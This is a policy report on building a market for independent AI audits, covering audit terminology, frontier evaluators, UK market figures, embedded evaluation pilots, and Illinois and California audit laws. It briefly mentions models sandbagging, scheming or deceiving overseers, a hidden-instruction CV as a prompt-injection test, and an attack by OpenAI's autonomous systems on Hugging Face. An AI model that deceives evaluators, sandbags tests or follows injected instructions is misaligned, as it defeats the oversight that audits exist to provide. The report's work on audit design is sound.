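# Building a market of independent AI auditors without overburdening small firms

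## What is an AI audit?

In an AI audit, an independent party examines an AI system, or the company that makes it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Accountants have long examined company books in this way, and inspectors do comparable work on aircraft, food and medical devices. Governments have begun to require outside audits of some AI developers, although few people are qualified to do the work and officials are still writing the rules for auditors. If private firms are to do most of this auditing, a working market will need enough competent auditors, reasons for them to be honest, and prices that a company of forty people can afford.

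People use the word "audit" loosely in AI. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) narrowed 4,259 documents on AI auditing to the 58 that examined how the parts of an AI system work together. Almost two-thirds of the 58 proposed a way of auditing rather than applying an existing one. The researchers used the aerospace industry as a comparison. There, an outside auditor follows a traceable process under a recognised standard and tests at the level where the fault could arise. A suspected fault in the whole aircraft, for example, calls for a test of the whole aircraft. Citing earlier research, Davis and colleagues note that much of what is called AI auditing has no independent oversight.

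### Tests, audits and certificates

Two invented products help distinguish the terms. Orrery is a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model no more than about a year behind the best available. Its developer employs several thousand people. Sieve is a hiring tool that ranks job applications. A forty-person company built it on Orrery and sells it.

An evaluation is a test of what a model or system can do or tends to do. Specialists might ask Orrery questions about growing pathogens and grade its answers. For Sieve, a tester might submit several thousand pairs of CVs that differ only in whether the name is a man's or a woman's, and compare the scores. Each test produces a measurement, but doesn't establish what gap between the scores would be acceptable or whether the version tested was the version on sale.

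An audit has to settle those questions. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, defines an audit as obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it meets requirements set in advance. Sieve's auditor would therefore begin with a criterion, such as a maximum gap in scores between the paired CVs. The auditor could use the maker's own evaluation as one piece of evidence, rerun part of it, look at how the company handles complaints and software updates, and then report whether the tool meets the criterion. An audit of Orrery could extend well beyond the model to the security of its files and how managers decide on a release.

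A certificate is a document that an independent body may issue to attest that a product, process or organisation met the requirements. An audit, by contrast, can end in reservations or a negative verdict. When a maker signs such a statement for itself, ISO/IEC calls it a declaration. Neither document is in itself a legal guarantee. ISO issues no certificates, though many carry the names of its standards. On its page *Conformity assessment*, ISO tells companies to find an external certification body.

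Conformity assessment is the broadest of these terms in the ISO/IEC vocabulary, where it covers any demonstration that something meets its requirements, including testing and certification. EU product law uses the term more narrowly, for the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements before sale. Sieve would need a conformity assessment because the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, classes hiring tools as high-risk systems. Depending on the product, the maker does the assessment itself or brings in a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for the task. Orrery on its own would not need a conformity assessment, because the Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models. Amendments now in force give Sieve's maker more time to prepare by moving the high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

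Assurance covers all of this work, from a single evaluation to a full audit, to the extent that it gives other people grounds to trust a claim about an AI system.

### Who does the checking

The ISO/IEC vocabulary classifies checks by who performs them. A first-party check is done by the maker. Sieve's engineers do one whenever they test their tool, and an internal audit department does the same at company level. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that frontier developers should have such departments to complement outside evaluation, and that these would give boards and regulators more confidence in the controls against catastrophic risks. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a supermarket chain that tries Sieve on last year's applications before buying it. ISO/IEC also includes regulators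 who protect consumers in this class. A third-party check is done by a person or organisation that is independent of the maker and has no user interest in the product.

Under the ISO/IEC definition, an outside consultant who acts on a company's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work. This matters for frontier models because outside testers do several different jobs for developers. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the industry group Frontier Model Forum on its member companies' practices, describes outsiders who confirm a developer's own evaluations, test the same safety claims with methods they choose themselves, or supply expertise or extra hands. A biologist who joins Orrery's testing team for a month may do excellent work, but if Orrery directs that work, it is hard to call it third-party, let alone an audit.

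Buyers and the public need third parties to assess AI systems because they cannot see enough to judge for themselves. The supermarket chain can count how Sieve ranked its own applicants, but not see the results at other employers or what the maker changed last month. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection. Outsiders can see even less of Orrery. Customers can send the model questions and read the answers, but the developer does not share the versions that only its staff use, the versions without safety filters, or much of what it knows about misuse. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how criminals got round a safeguard would help others do the same. The developer's own claim that Orrery is safe is not enough, because the developer profits from selling it and a careless competitor can make the same claim while spending less.

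A third-party audit depends on a chain of organisations. A standard-setter, such as ISO or a public agency, writes the criteria. An accreditation body formally confirms that an auditor or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work, which is called accreditation. Its authority may come from government, from contracts or only from the market's acceptance. The auditor examines the auditee, which is the firm under audit, and produces a report that others rely on, such as customers, insurers or regulators.

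At the start of 2026, frontier AI had no generally accepted set of detailed audit criteria, and it was not obvious who the auditors would be. Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, founded AVERI, a nonprofit institute that promotes frontier audits. He suggested in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) that existing accounting, assurance and testing firms could move into the work, or that new companies could be formed to do it.

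Under the common auditee-pays model, the audited firm chooses and pays its auditor. The readers who most need an honest verdict do not pay for the audit. ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another's control and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. An auditor that hopes to be rehired next year may therefore be independent but not impartial.

### One audit from start to finish

Proposals for frontier audits take their basic steps from financial auditing. Suppose that Orrery's developer commissions an audit before it releases a new version.

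The developer and the auditors first agree on the scope. They list the risks to examine, which might include deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of its files, and harm to users such as emotional dependence. They agree on criteria, which may come from law, published standards or the developer's own promises. They also choose how much confidence the audit should provide, since an audit that takes most records on trust costs far less than one that could uncover deliberate deception. A proposed scale, the AI Assurance Levels, names four degrees of confidence. Narrowing the scope is probably the easiest way to get a clean report that means very little, so the auditors should record each exclusion and the reason for it, and should be free to widen the audit if they find something that warrants it.

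A contract then sets out what the auditors may inspect, how they may use and store it, who is liable for a leak, and how the parties will resolve disputes. The fee must not depend on the result. Auditors can also register their test plans in advance, including the measures and pass marks, so that nobody can change them after seeing the results.

A frontier audit differs most from an ordinary product test in its need for access to non-public material. At a minimum, the auditors need to query Orrery through its programming interface without tight limits on volume. For more confidence, they may have to inspect the model's internal workings, train it further, or use a version without safety filters to see the worst it could do if the filters failed. They will also want incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes, and records of computing power, which can reveal an undisclosed training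 run.

A leak of such material could badly damage the developer, so auditors may have to work on monitored laptops or in a closed environment at the developer's offices. The auditors' tests need protection too, because later results lose much of their value if the developer can watch the testing or train Orrery on the questions.

The auditors now gather evidence. They rerun some of the developer's evaluations, add their own, interview staff and check the answers against the records. They confirm that the model under test is the one customers will get. They also have to consider whether Orrery is sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability in a test. If the developer withholds something without a good reason, the auditors should count the refusal against it, as is established practice in financial auditing.

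The auditors send draft findings to the developer, who can correct factual errors and supply context the auditors missed. This step needs firm limits because the developer will be tempted to negotiate the findings. The auditors therefore record the developer's objections and their own replies, and an arbitrator can take up any unresolved disputes.

The full report gives the scope, the level of confidence, the conclusions, the reasoning and any recommended repairs. It goes to the developer's board and senior executives, and in some cases to a regulator. The public gets a summary, which the auditors confirm is fair. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has already done something similar to this last step. It reviewed an unredacted document from the developer Anthropic about the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, and could then tell the public whether the deletions in the published version were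 reasonable.

A favourable conclusion holds only for the version and settings the auditors examined. If the developer loosens Orrery's safety filters a month later, its customers will be using a partly unaudited model.

### The firms under audit

An audit of Sieve could follow the same steps on a smaller scale, but the company that sells Sieve does not own Orrery and cannot let an auditor look inside it.

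Throughout the industry, obligations and access are split among several firms in this way. A model developer trains a general-purpose model and offers it to others. A business that builds on another's model, like Sieve's maker, adds its own instructions, data and software and sells the result. A deployer, like the supermarket chain, uses the finished system in its own work. One company can have several of these roles. The AI Act's word "provider" can cover both the developer of a model and the maker of a system built on it, so it helps to check which of these a given provider supplies.

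The business in the middle may not be able to meet its responsibilities alone. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system. The supermarket chain would learn little from a clean audit of Orrery about whether Sieve ranks people fairly, because any unfairness could come from what Sieve's maker added. Dependence on the developer is also a commercial risk. Belo, an Argentine financial start-up in the same review, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. Its only recourse was a Google Form. EU law is also unclear about how much a business can modify somebody else's model before it takes on a developer's legal duties.

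A firm's size matters as well as its role, because lawmakers often give smaller firms lighter duties. To qualify for an EU size class, a firm must stay under the staff limit and within at least one of two financial limits.

| Class | Staff | Annual turnover, or balance sheet total | Companies in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | under 10 | €2 million, or €2 million | 24.2 million |
| Small | under 50 | €10 million, or €10 million | 1.4 million |
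| Medium | under 250 | €50 million, or €43 million | 211,000 |
| Small mid-cap | under 750 | €150 million, or €129 million | about 38,000 |

In debates about AI audits, "small firms" usually means all micro, small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). A European Commission recommendation of May 2025 added a class called the small mid-cap, and the Luxembourg Chamber of Commerce's *EU Policy Note Omnibus IV* lists its limits alongside the SME ceiling. According to EUbusiness, about 94% of EU companies are micro enterprises, and only about 5,400 are above the small mid-cap limit.

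The AI Act now extends several of its SME concessions to small mid-caps, which ACT's *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026), a trade group's guide to the amendments, describes as companies with under 750 employees and €150 million in turnover. In November 2026 the European Parliament approved a higher limit for rules on data protection records, batteries and several other matters, as První zprávy reported in *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026). Under that limit, a small mid-cap would have fewer than 1,000 staff and either turnover up to €200 million or a balance sheet up to €172 million. The Council of the EU, where the member governments sit, still has to adopt it. If it does, a company of 900 people could be a small mid-cap under the rules on data protection records and a large company under the AI Act. Sieve's maker, which has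 forty staff, is a small enterprise under either set of rules as long as its turnover or its balance sheet stays within €10 million, even if its tool sorts many thousands of job applicants a day.

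## Who sells AI audits and evaluations today, and who buys them?

Orrery's developer and Sieve's maker would buy audits and evaluations in different markets. Sieve's maker could get quotes from many consultants, testing firms and certification bodies. Perhaps ten organisations in the world could do a serious audit or evaluation of Orrery, and some of the best known would not charge for it.

### What the sellers offer

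Specialist evaluators work mostly on frontier models. METR measures models' ability to complete long, difficult tasks alone and reviews developers' own risk reports. METR says one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Its *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that tested for strategic deception and sabotage and compared the results with those of pre-release versions and other recent OpenAI models. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, studies model behaviour and builds software for examining what AI agents do. SecureBio specialises in biological risks.

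A developer usually gives an outside evaluation team a subject and lets it choose the method. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work or mount cyberattacks.

Most of this work is evaluation rather than audit. METR explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything. An audit needs agreed criteria, and these do not exist yet for the gravest risks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. An evaluator can therefore report what it found in Orrery, but it has no accepted pass mark to apply.

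Security testers such as Gray Swan attack models and the products built on them. They have a wider market than the evaluators because they can often work through a product's ordinary interface. A tester could send Sieve a CV containing hidden instructions to rank the applicant first, without needing anything from Orrery's developer. Frontier developers buy this work too. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named Pattern Labs, a security firm since renamed Irregular, among the outside testers of its o3 model, along with METR, Apollo and the US and British state institutes. These testers received early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates.

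The state institutes are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both of which had "safety" in their names until 2025. They test frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. As public bodies, they do not depend on fees and can draw on government knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that a private tester would struggle to get.

Large accounting firms sell reviews of governance and controls, mainly to companies that already hire them for other work. These firms know how to sample records, question managers and write an opinion that a board will read, but they need specialists to test the model itself.

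The consulting firm Accenture is moving into evaluating frontier AI. Under a September 2026 agreement, its AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in the success of the technology it will evaluate.

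Certification bodies mostly examine how a company manages its AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which a company controls its use of AI. Auditors read the documents, interview staff and check a sample of records. If the company passes, it normally gets a three-year certificate with yearly checks. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out the competence and impartiality that certifiers need to certify companies against 42001. Accreditation bodies can use it to decide which certifiers to approve.

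With such a certificate, Sieve's maker could show customers that it has a process for finding and fixing bias, but not how much bias remains in Sieve. Customers would need a product test to learn that. The British Standards Institution sells one that examines a system's algorithms, models and datasets to verify that it performs as intended.

Insurers have also begun to sponsor standards. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company created AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that combines an audit with technical tests and links the result to insurance cover. The standard's natural customers are companies that sell agents to large businesses, not the developers of the underlying models.

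AVERI, Miles Brundage's institute, studies how frontier audits should work and tries to persuade developers, governments and insurers to adopt them. It doesn't sell audits, so it belongs to none of the groups above.

### What the British figures count

The UK government has made the most detailed public estimate of a national market. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK and employed 12,572 people. The firms generated about £1.01 billion of gross value added, which is the value of their output minus the goods and services they bought in.

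| Type of supplier | Firms |
|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 |
| Diversified firms, which also sell other things | 182 |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 |
| Companies that do assurance in-house | 33 |

Only the 84 specialists have assurance as their core business. An earlier government study found 17 such firms. The 84 produce about £360 million of the value added, an average of a little over £4 million each. Most are small or medium-sized firms.

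Nearly half of the 524 firms are AI developers or do the work in-house, and much of what they produce would therefore be first-party checking under the ISO/IEC definitions. At the time of the count, specialists and developers together employed 96% of the workforce. The other 215 firms, which are diversified, had around 500 jobs in this line of business, or between two and three each.

The count also defines assurance broadly, including advice, training and help with internal procedures as well as software for testing AI systems. A consultant who helps a bank write an AI policy is counted alongside a laboratory that tests for bias. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) acknowledges that third-party firms are a relatively small part of the market and that the quality of what the market sells is unclear. It cites a World Privacy Forum finding that up to 38% of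 AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. The roadmap also gives a figure of 161 "UK-based" assurance firms, from the same 2024 research. This is hard to reconcile with the total of 524, though many of those firms may have their headquarters abroad.

Few of these firms could assess a frontier model. They would need researchers who can draw out abilities a model does not readily show, a lot of computing power, security that a developer would trust with its secrets, and above all the developer's permission. British assurance providers already report trouble getting information about much more ordinary systems and hiring people with the full mix of skills. The count also leaves out nonprofit and academic organisations, and nonprofits do a good part of frontier evaluation.

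Official projections for the market in 2035 are £6.53 billion and £18.8 billion. The lower figure, from the 2024 report, assumes that the market keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years, with many of today's barriers still in place. The higher figure, from the foreword to the 2025 roadmap, assumes that the barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed. That assumption probably explains most of the gap, because demand for assurance follows the use of AI. The market was worth £1.01 billion in 2024, so the lower figure implies growth of about 18% a year and the higher one about 30%.

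The minister's 2024 foreword wrongly presented the lower figure as what government action would achieve. Neither figure is a forecast for independent audits. If developers kept their current share, the market could reach £18.8 billion with companies that make AI still doing most of the checking.

### Getting inside a frontier developer

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models that a developer lent them shortly before release. They now want to see training, internal use and the decisions made between the two. METR tried an early form of this in February and March 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. The companies decided which non-public facts could be published, but METR could state in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, apart from the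 exceptions it flagged, the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions.

In embedded evaluation, evaluators work at the company's own offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

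Three of these arrangements differ in ways that affect what the public will learn:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Internal tools, on terms similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests |
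| Right to publish | Yes, and Anthropic has no veto over findings | Two public reports | A public report under Transluce's editorial control, but nothing on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can black out set categories and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |

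The Anthropic terms come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Apollo described its team in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce set out its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

From August to October 2026, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

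Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information for this project, which looks broader than the set categories in the October terms. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping rival developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

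METR also used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but, contrary to Anthropic's view, thought it plausible that they had crossed an early warning threshold. I would give this disagreement more weight than any contractual promise of independence if the public did not still have to take METR's word for much of the evidence.

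OpenAI's scheme is narrower. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

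Apollo is also restricted in what it can publish from its conversations with OpenAI staff. If an engineer mentions that the team skipped a safety test, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This protection is useful, but readers still wouldn't learn what information was missing.

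OpenAI's other two agreements are with METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and it could well count as first-party checking under the ISO/IEC definitions if OpenAI directs it.

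METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, although the developers supply computing power or free use of their models. An evaluator that refuses fees has no income from the developer to lose, but it still needs the developer to grant it access again next year. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team and decides on every request for more access. Donors have to cover the salaries, which limits how many such teams can exist. Anthropic hopes to suggest ways for governments to fund and otherwise support this work by mid-December 2026, according to EconoTimes.

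Because these terms vary so much, readers need to know the conditions behind each report. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot, and will also report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. AEF-1 does not supply the missing pass marks for models, so an evaluation could meet the standard in full and still fall short of an audit.

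### Why companies buy

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology found that most users of assurance wanted it mainly to reduce reputational risk and might not appreciate its other benefits. Frontier developers have also felt reputational pressure. Altman promised access after public worry about catastrophic risk had grown and details had emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the AI company Hugging Face.

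Laws create demand for AI assurance even outside their own territory. British buyers increasingly look to the EU AI Act and New York City's rules on hiring tools when they choose assurance services. Political promises also create some demand. Anthropic and other developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge lets the company decide whom to invite and what to show them.

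Corporate customers matter most to a business like Sieve's maker. A supermarket chain's purchasing department may ask for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate because it cannot test the tool itself. Many customers of Britain's specialist assurance firms are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where companies are used to outside checks. Buyers in other sectors may not know what to ask for. In the British survey of industry, 94% of respondents were familiar with compliance audits, but only 62% with bias audits and 35% with red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail).

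Insurers can create demand by making cover depend on an audit, as with AIUC-1, but this business is still new. Governments could create more demand than they do now by requiring audits in tenders for the AI they buy for hospitals and benefit offices. The near-term actions in the UK government's roadmap are a consortium to build a profession, a skills framework, work on information needs and an £11 million innovation fund, none of which requires a public body to buy anything.

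### Prices and rivals

Sellers rarely publish prices, partly because the work varies widely between clients, but staff time gives a rough idea of the cost at the frontier. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took a little over half a person-year, and Apollo's pilot will take about two person-years if all six people work on it full time. If such a specialist costs $400,000 a year with overheads, a figure used only for illustration, METR's project would come to about $210,000 and Apollo's to $800,000, before any computing costs. Either sum would be small for a frontier developer, but the larger could equal a good part of the annual payroll at Sieve's maker.

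Delays in ordinary certification can hurt firms as much as the fees. The British roadmap cites a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. The survey found that approval took six months to a year on average and that the cost deterred many firms. A wait that long would be hard for a start-up that updates its product every two weeks.

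Competition is strongest in advice, governance reviews and testing software, which hundreds of firms can sell without anyone's permission. Certification against ISO/IEC 42001 should become competitive too, since accredited certifiers follow the same rules and buyers can compare their quotes. Security testing is only partly competitive, because many firms can attack a finished product but few have the experience to test a frontier model for dangerous cyber abilities.

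Embedded evaluation has only a handful of suppliers and hardly more customers. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If it fell out with a developer, that developer would have few comparable evaluators to choose from, and METR would have just as few other developers to work with. Evaluators that take no fee cannot compete on price, so they compete for access, which developers grant.

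## Which laws require AI audits, and of whom?

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to get an annual audit, which will take away some of their control over outside access. California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate AI auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. The EU will require outside checks on some high-risk AI systems but let the makers of many others do their own assessments. Orrery's developer has to follow all of these rules. None of these laws will require Sieve's maker to hire an outside auditor, although New York City already requires employers to get a bias audit for hiring tools of this kind.

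### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, after it passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The Act borrows heavily from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which make large developers describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but Illinois is the first state to add an audit requirement. The description alone is only a company's own statement of policy, according to Latham & Watkins' guide *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

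The audit duty applies to a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and that had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, together with its affiliates. Because affiliates count, a small laboratory inside a large group can be covered even if its own revenue is low. A developer that exceeds the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold must publish basic facts about its models and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need an audit. Sieve's maker is far below both thresholds.

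A large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the Act, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Section 10 requires the developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how it identifies and manages catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Section 10 also covers the safety summaries that accompany new models, regular reports to the state on risks from internal use, and false statements about risk.

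The required audit covers only part of the Act. The duty to report critical incidents within 72 hours and most of the whistleblower protections are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to examine them. Latham & Watkins, however, describes the audit as covering the whole Act.

Developers set many of the audit criteria themselves, because they write their own frameworks. Suppose that Orrery commits in its framework to adding safeguards once the model gives novices a certain amount of help with a dangerous laboratory task. The auditor can check whether the company ran the test, got the result it reported and added the safeguards. The Act doesn't require the auditor to say whether the company set the limit too high. This allows audits to take place without agreed pass marks for frontier models, but a clean report will mean only that the developer kept its own commitments, which will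 be more demanding for some developers than for others.

#### Who may do the audit

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. Latham & Watkins expects the rules to shrink the pool of candidates considerably in the short term, since financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence.

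The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" refers to an established body of rules for financial audits. Frontier AI has no equivalent, and the Act doesn't direct any agency to write one.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can still pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The Act has few other rules on independence. It does not limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor, explicitly ban the auditor from selling the developer other services, or define "financial interest". The lack of a definition could matter for Accenture, given its investment agreement with Anthropic.

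#### What the auditor and the public see

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act, but it may restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to read the documents on its premises. The Act doesn't expressly give auditors a right to interview staff or run tests on a model. A careful auditor of Orrery would want to do both, and would be wise to get those rights written into the contract.

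The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied and describe any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommended improvements. It must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority. The report also names the audit staff, discloses their conflicts of interest, explains the methods and the kind of information reviewed, and is signed by the lead auditor.

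Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must explain the nature of each redaction as far as it safely can. The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General also receive the redacted copy. If they ask for access to the report, the developer can still apply the permitted redactions. The auditor doesn't have to say whether the redactions were fair, though METR did so when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. This seems to me the weakest part of the scheme, because the audited company initially decides what even its regulator can read.

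The Act also sets no deadline for finishing the audit. Developers must engage an auditor from January 2028, but the first public reports could easily come out late that year or in 2029.

Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual sales. A large developer is likely to worry more about publicity than the fine, because customers and prosecutors could read a report of material deviations on its own website.

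A developer may eventually be able to follow a federal rule instead. The state agency would first have to find that the rule's requirements, including its requirement for independent audits, were substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter.

### California's rules for auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 does not require anyone to engage an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating AI in California, according to the final text reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 regulates auditors and does not require audits either. The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* wrongly suggests that the laws do.

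#### Designated verifiers

SB 813 creates an official status, independent verification organisation (IVO), for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the application requirements and designation criteria, and draw up procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. Applicants must show their qualifications and explain which benchmarks, measures and methods they propose to use.

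The agency must consider at least an applicant's ability to assess risks, the expertise of its staff, how it manages conflicts of interest, and its independence from the company it assesses. An IVO can charge that company "reasonable market rates" but cannot accept a fee that depends on the result. It can lose its status for reasons that include misleading statements in reports, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes to its funding.

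The law gives auditees only a modest reason to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Earlier drafts offered much more protection. One would have made certification by an approved private body a defence to liability, and the next would have created a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Without those protections, demand for audits will have to come from customers, insurers or later laws. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary.

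#### The registry

AB 1405 has more force, because from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. A consultant who checks whether a chatbot company has the safety procedures that California requires would have to register. METR probably would not have to register to measure how long Orrery can work alone, because that measures the model's abilities.

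Registration mostly requires disclosure. The auditor supplies its contact details, any accreditations, the Californian laws under which it works, its standard procedure, and the basis for any claims about accuracy. The agency publishes this information, issues a number that must appear in the auditor's advertising, and takes reports of misconduct from the public. The agency doesn't have to test an auditor's competence before registering it. The annual fee cannot exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme, which should keep registration affordable for small audit firms.

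The rules of conduct are more detailed than those in Illinois:

- An auditor cannot take on a client if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such a tie.
- It cannot audit a system or control that it materially helped to design, build or run.
- People working on the audit cannot seek or accept a job with the auditee while it is under way.
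- A former employee of the auditee who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before working on it.
- The team must have the knowledge and skills for the particular audit.

An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the auditee for a year after the audit. The final law drops this restriction, so an auditor could start discussing a job with the company days after signing a favourable report.

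Every report must explain what the auditor could not assess and any material gaps in access or evidence. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report to the auditee but not to the public, which would find these disclosures useful. Auditors must keep their supporting records for at least ten years. A violation can lead to removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General, after notice and a chance to correct it.

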